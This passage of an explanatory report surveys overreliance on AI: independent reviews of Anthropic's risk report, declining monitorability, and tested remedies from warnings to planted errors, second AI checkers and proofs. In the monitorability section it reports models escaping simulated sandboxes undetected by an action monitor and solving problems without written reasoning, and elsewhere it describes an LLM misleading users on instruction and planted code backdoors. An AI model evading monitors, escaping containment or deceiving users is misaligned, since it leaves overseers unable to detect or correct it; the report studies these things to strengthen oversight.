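In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than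 the public evidence suggested.

A reader can agree with the report's conclusion and still reject its argument, and the difference matters to anyone relying on the report. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the reassurance weakens with each stronger model. Good evidence about how the models behave, and about whether staff would notice if they misbehaved, might stay reassuring for longer.

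The October review was itself limited. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions and no conclusions changed. METR had extensive non-public data for a second review in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

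The tests behind such judgements are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. A saturated test can't show how much better one model is than another, because both score at or near the maximum. Testing stronger models means devising harder tasks and, to compare the models with people, paying experts to do the same tasks.

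Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) concerning chemical and biological weapons, as rud.is describes. The cause may have been an engineering error rather than misplaced trust, but regularly testing the filter with sample requests it should block could have exposed the gap either way.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

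Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers often have another model read it for signs of problems. OpenAI found that monitors did far better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Reading the reasoning can show a reviewer where to look, but it does not verify the work.

This source of clues may be shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, AISI reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than it had expected. In one of its tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).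 The earlier models that AISI tested had only solved problems that would take about six minutes at most. Such answers give a reviewer no steps to follow, so the reviewer must check them some other way.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

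The models were following instructions, so this experiment doesn't show that they would try to escape unprompted. The more immediate consequence for staff is that a lack of alerts from a monitor is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a company that keeps the same monitor while its models improve, and still treats a lack of alerts as good news, could become overreliant without changing its practices.

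### The companies' safeguards

The safeguards listed in Anthropic's risk report include code review, sandboxes, automatic blocking of some actions and later scans of its models' activity. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November the company said it had strengthened its test environments after the break-ins, temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that need it. The company also advised developers to compare AI graders with human experts and to report how uncertain their results are.

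In October Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, which should make later reviews less dependent on what the company chooses to write down. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who supports the move but says that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His concern is reasonable, because the outside reviewers, like the staff, have more material than they can read.

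Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether staff understand a sample of their work, instead of trying to read everything. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or code and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. A widespread problem would take few audits to detect. If staff could not explain a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits to reach the same chance.

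No company has yet tried these audits, and staff who can explain a design perfectly may still have missed a fault in the code. The audits also wouldn't cover why a trained model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain that, because nobody in the industry understands these models well enough.

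## Which remedies have been tested, and how well did they work?

Researchers have tested several other remedies for overreliance. Most of the trials were short and used written cases, so they show whether a remedy can help in the short term but not whether an office would keep using it for years.

### Warnings and training

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes were among the easiest remedies to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and these students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by AI still influenced them.

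A warning raises doubts about every answer equally, which may not be enough to make checking worthwhile. Using the figures given earlier, the analyst who summarises contracts would have to believe that more than 6% of the summaries were wrong before checking them was worthwhile. The true rate is 2%, so a warning could change her behaviour only by making her overestimate the tool's error rate.

Warnings may not protect the organisation much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

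Evidence for training is thinner than its popularity suggests. In the 2025 Pakistani trial, which had no untrained group, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored about 14 points lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. Only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. Teaching people where a particular tool tends to fail looks more promising, based on the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues described earlier.

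The timing of training may matter too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An employer could therefore show new users several of the tool's real mistakes in their first week, before they see a run of good answers and stop checking. No trial seems to have compared this with the same training given later.

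### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, an approach called cognitive forcing. Participants made decisions about nutrition with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation next to each suggestion. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

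Forcing people to decide first can also use up the time that the AI was meant to save. Suppose a claims assessor needs eight minutes to decide a claim alone and three minutes with an AI's recommendation. If she must reach her own view first on every claim, she saves no time. If she does so on a random quarter of claims, her average is 4.25 minutes, which keeps most of the saving but protects only that quarter. The approach suits decisions such as approving or refusing a claim, but it is much harder to apply to an AI-written report, because the reviewer would have to write her own report first.

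Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before they see an LLM's, but they have not tested whether this improves judgement. They warn that a wrong first estimate can become an anchor, and that compulsory checks can become a formality. Accountants who have written down a figure may keep it even when the LLM's estimate is right, so a trial of this remedy should count the good advice they reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

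### A traffic light for doubtful answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial of a gentler method in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians had training in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light-style signal. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families.

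Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and physicians who received the extra signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The improvement is useful, but the wide margin means the true effect could be small. Because the physicians received both signals together, the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure helped or the case-by-case rating produced the whole gain.

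The study design may also overstate how well the traffic light works. Researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so other LLMs had little reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong on its own, perhaps because the case is misleading, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light. A physician who would have hesitated might then follow the wrong recommendation. Testing the light on errors ChatGPT made on its own would show how often this happens.

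### Explanations

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people correct its mistakes, using tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not make the team more accurate than a simpler display of the AI's confidence. The maze experiments described earlier found that explanations helped only when they made an error easy to spot.

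*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of an AI's explanation matters. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

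| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 was right | Gain over no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. The ranked list of possible diagnoses did worst, although doctors are trained to compare them. When the top answer on the list was wrong, radiologists who saw it gave that answer in most cases. Some may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own, but this is unlikely to have happened more than twice as often in one randomly chosen group as in another.

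It is less clear that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. GPT-4 was right more often in that format, in 16 of the 20 cases against 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first diagnosis on its list, so part of the gain could come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. It had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help made the most difference.

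The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of the single diagnosis. That is a little extra reading for a difficult scan, but a council officer with 70 letters a day would probably skip it.

### Systems that withhold doubtful advice

A system that can detect which of its answers are doubtful could hide them and leave those cases to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2026). The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician did three cases alone and then six with an AI that rated how likely each cause was.

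The researchers randomly split the clinicians into two groups for those six cases. One group saw every AI rating. Instead of each doubtful rating, the other group saw a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. They had to tick a box confirming that the message was not an opinion about the patient before they could continue. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's rating was doubtful, and nearly all of those ratings were wrong.

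| | Alone | With the AI's wrong ratings | With those ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad advice removed the unnecessary treatments that the advice had caused, but not the missed treatments. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 when working alone and 42 when the AI withheld its rating. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

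The clinicians seem to have taken a missing rating as a mild "no", despite the box they had ticked. West Midlands Police made nearly the opposite mistake when an officer took an empty record to mean that information was missing, and a chatbot filled the gap. Another possibility is that the visible ratings drew the clinicians' attention away from the unrated cause. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but they also differed from the rest in age and training.

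A real system would probably do worse than this one. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and withheld every wrong rating along with a few right ones. A hospital's system would have to guess which of its ratings were wrong, so it would show some bad advice and hide more good advice. However, the clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so some of the later decline may be due to tiredness or haste. Tiredness or haste would not explain why unnecessary treatments went back to normal while missed ones did not.

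### Planted errors

Because airport security staff see thousands of harmless bags for every dangerous one, many airports test them with false threats. The system projects an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener it was a test once she has spotted it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require such systems, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

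People are more likely to miss things that are rare, and this is hard to change. Researchers have tried making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at, but neither solved the problem.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets help people spot rare ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, in displays that contained a T only one time in ten. In one half of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra displays to the usual 250. At least half of the extra displays contained a T, and the researchers revealed the answer after each one. With these additions, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. They also took about 8% longer over displays with no T.

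The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went to shapes resembling that letter, but that they did not look at more of the display. Planting invented citations might therefore make staff better at spotting invented citations but no better at noticing when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

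Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's answers and sees whether staff reject them. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send to their own staff. An LLM can produce the mistakes itself. For example, GPT-4o mini usually answered a question about a patient's heart sounds correctly, but gave a convincing wrong answer when told to mislead the user.

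Hunter and colleagues warn that a mistake planted in a drill could reach a patient or client, so somebody must be able to stop it in time. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to a chatbot that their employer can't see. They suggest debriefing staff after each drill and starting with a simple notice to those who missed the mistake.

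A firm can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 50 errors in a month's AI drafts, and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%, along with 12 genuine errors. If the genuine errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 20, and reviewers missed about 8. A random audit finds genuine errors directly, but when they are rare it finds too few to measure how well reviewers catch them. In 300 drafts with a 2% error rate, an auditor would expect only six. However, planting errors will lead the firm to underestimate how many real ones are missed if its invented errors are easier to spot than the AI's own.

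*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers deliberately plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with misleading information as one way to test whether human review is meaningful. But no published trial seems to have planted errors in an organisation's everyday AI outputs and measured whether staff then caught more genuine errors. The medical trials planted errors only to measure how physicians responded at the time.

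The same method works on automated checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows a project in which AI agents wrote both the code and its tests. The woman running it recreated past failures and confirmed that the tests caught them, because, she said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." This helps when an agent writes tests that confirm its own misunderstanding, but only for failures somebody has already thought of.

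### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check the work at little cost and without fatigue, but how much it catches varies widely. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten academic papers containing 100 planted errors, some made by deleting a sentence that readers would need to judge the study. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93.

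The pooled figure suggests that the models missed partly different errors, so a mix of models probably checks much better than one. But the tests used planted errors rather than ones an AI had made. Models that would all write the same false statement may also all fail to notice it, and these tests can't rule that out.

Adding checkers also adds false alarms, which *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* did not count. An AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Researchers examined all of them and confirmed 263 (83%). The other 53 took time to check, though fewer than one per paper seems tolerable. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, the same checker found 60%, so a paper it passed could easily still contain errors.

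An AI reviewer needs something to check drafts against. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model reviewed AI drafts containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the source material.

| Lookups allowed | Drafts in which the reviewer caught the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With no lookups, the reviewer caught nothing, however capable it was. An office that pastes a report into a second chatbot and asks whether it looks right may be getting the equivalent of this no-lookup review.

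The reviewer also stopped checking when errors were rare, much as the analyst did. The researchers told it that a lookup took three minutes and an error that got through lost ten hours, so nine lookups saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In nearly all its reviews, it checked either every line or none, and it switched from one to the other near that rate. That is sensible given its instructions, but if a firm enters only its own losses and not its clients', the reviewer will skip checks for the same reason the firm's staff do.

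### AI checkers that accept another tool's word

Checks in a chain can fail together if each accepts the one before it. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with LLMs that look for security flaws in code. Developers often give such an LLM notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers took 916 pairs of functions, each a flawed version and its repaired version, and sometimes added false notes. False assurances described a missing safety check as present, and false alarms described a present check as missing.

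False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that the LLMs detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

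An alarm seems to prompt a search for the missing check, while an assurance seems to direct attention elsewhere. People make the same kind of omission error, as when Skitka's students missed events that the computer had not flagged. An "all clear" from an earlier tool therefore needs more scrutiny than a warning, though most organisations probably give it less.

Telling the LLM to be careful did not work reliably. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of code. On a new set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. A firm that adjusts its instructions until they work on a few dozen examples may similarly overestimate how well they work on new cases.

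Separating the check from the judgement worked better. The LLM first checked each note against the code, and a second run then judged the code with the refuted notes marked as wrong. In a test that Liu and Gao had specified in advance, detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat. A second model's rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls to the model. Hiding the refuted notes helped less than showing them as refuted. This fits what Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians, where leaving information out also did not have the same effect as correcting it.

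### Outputs that are easy to check

Some remedies change the output instead of the person or the checker, for example by linking every claim to the passage that supports it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested such a tool on court files from debt lawsuits in which the defendant had not responded. Before ruling for the creditor, a court should confirm several facts, such as the balance when the lender wrote off the debt and whether the claim is too old. The assistant gave an answer on each fact and cited the supporting passage in the file.

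Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it, which implies that accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94% and errors fell by nearly half. They were also 24% to 34% faster, whereas most remedies improve accuracy but slow people down. Errors fell by 62% on the written-off balance and by 47% on the date of the last payment, both of which a reader can confirm at a glance once she knows where to look. The time saving was unclear on questions that require more interpretation, such as whether the person had agreed to the debt.

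The tool would offer less protection when a cited source is real but doesn't support the claim, the problem that misled the dermatology physicians described earlier. It also can't show what it left out, so a reviewer who follows every link may still miss a letter elsewhere in the file that contradicts what the assistant found.

In software and mathematics, an output can come with a proof that a computer checks. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An AI or a person writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small, well-tested checking program confirms every step. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how the AI found it or whether the AI usually makes mistakes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to produce such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

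A proof covers only what somebody specified. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and specifies only that the result must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer and returns an empty list could be validly proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no names out of order. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same customers as the original. Similarly, a proof that a file-sharing program never crashes does not show whether an outsider can open a confidential link.

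People therefore still have to check the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program but can be difficult to read. If an AI writes the specification too, and nobody reads it, the organisation is still relying on unchecked output. Most office work can't be checked this way at all. Nobody could write a formal specification for a fair account of the disorder in Amsterdam, so no proof could have shown whether West Midlands Police's report was fair.

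### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Several experiments | Little or none | Almost nothing | Casts the same doubt on right and wrong answers |
| General course on AI | One trial, with no untrained group | Unknown; trained physicians still scored 14 points lower with flawed advice | 20 hours per person | Doesn't identify which answer is wrong |
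| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments | Less overreliance | Much of the time saved; users dislike it | A wrong first answer becomes an anchor |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light | Randomised trial, 72 physicians | 7.6 points better | Three more models per case | Green light when the models share an error |
| Step-by-step explanation | Randomised experiment, 101 radiologists | 12.2 points better than no AI; unclear how much came from better advice | Three times as much to read | Plausible reasons for a wrong answer |
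| Withholding doubtful advice | Randomised experiment, 259 clinicians | 55% right, against 50% with bad advice and 62% alone | A reliable way to identify doubtful advice | People take silence as "no" |
| Planted errors | Letter searches by students; airport practice; apparently no workplace trial with AI | More rare targets found | Extra items to review; staff trust | Helps mainly with errors like those planted |
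| Second AI | Tests with planted errors | 30 to 71 of 100 errors caught by one model, 93 by several | Extra model runs; false alarms | Accepts an assurance, or has no source to check |
| Linked sources | Study of court-file review | 5.3 points better and 24–34% faster | Building the links | A real source that doesn't support the claim; omissions |
| Machine-checked proof | Proofs for 123 software libraries | Near-certainty about the specified property | Writing and reading the specification | Leaves out whatever nobody specified |
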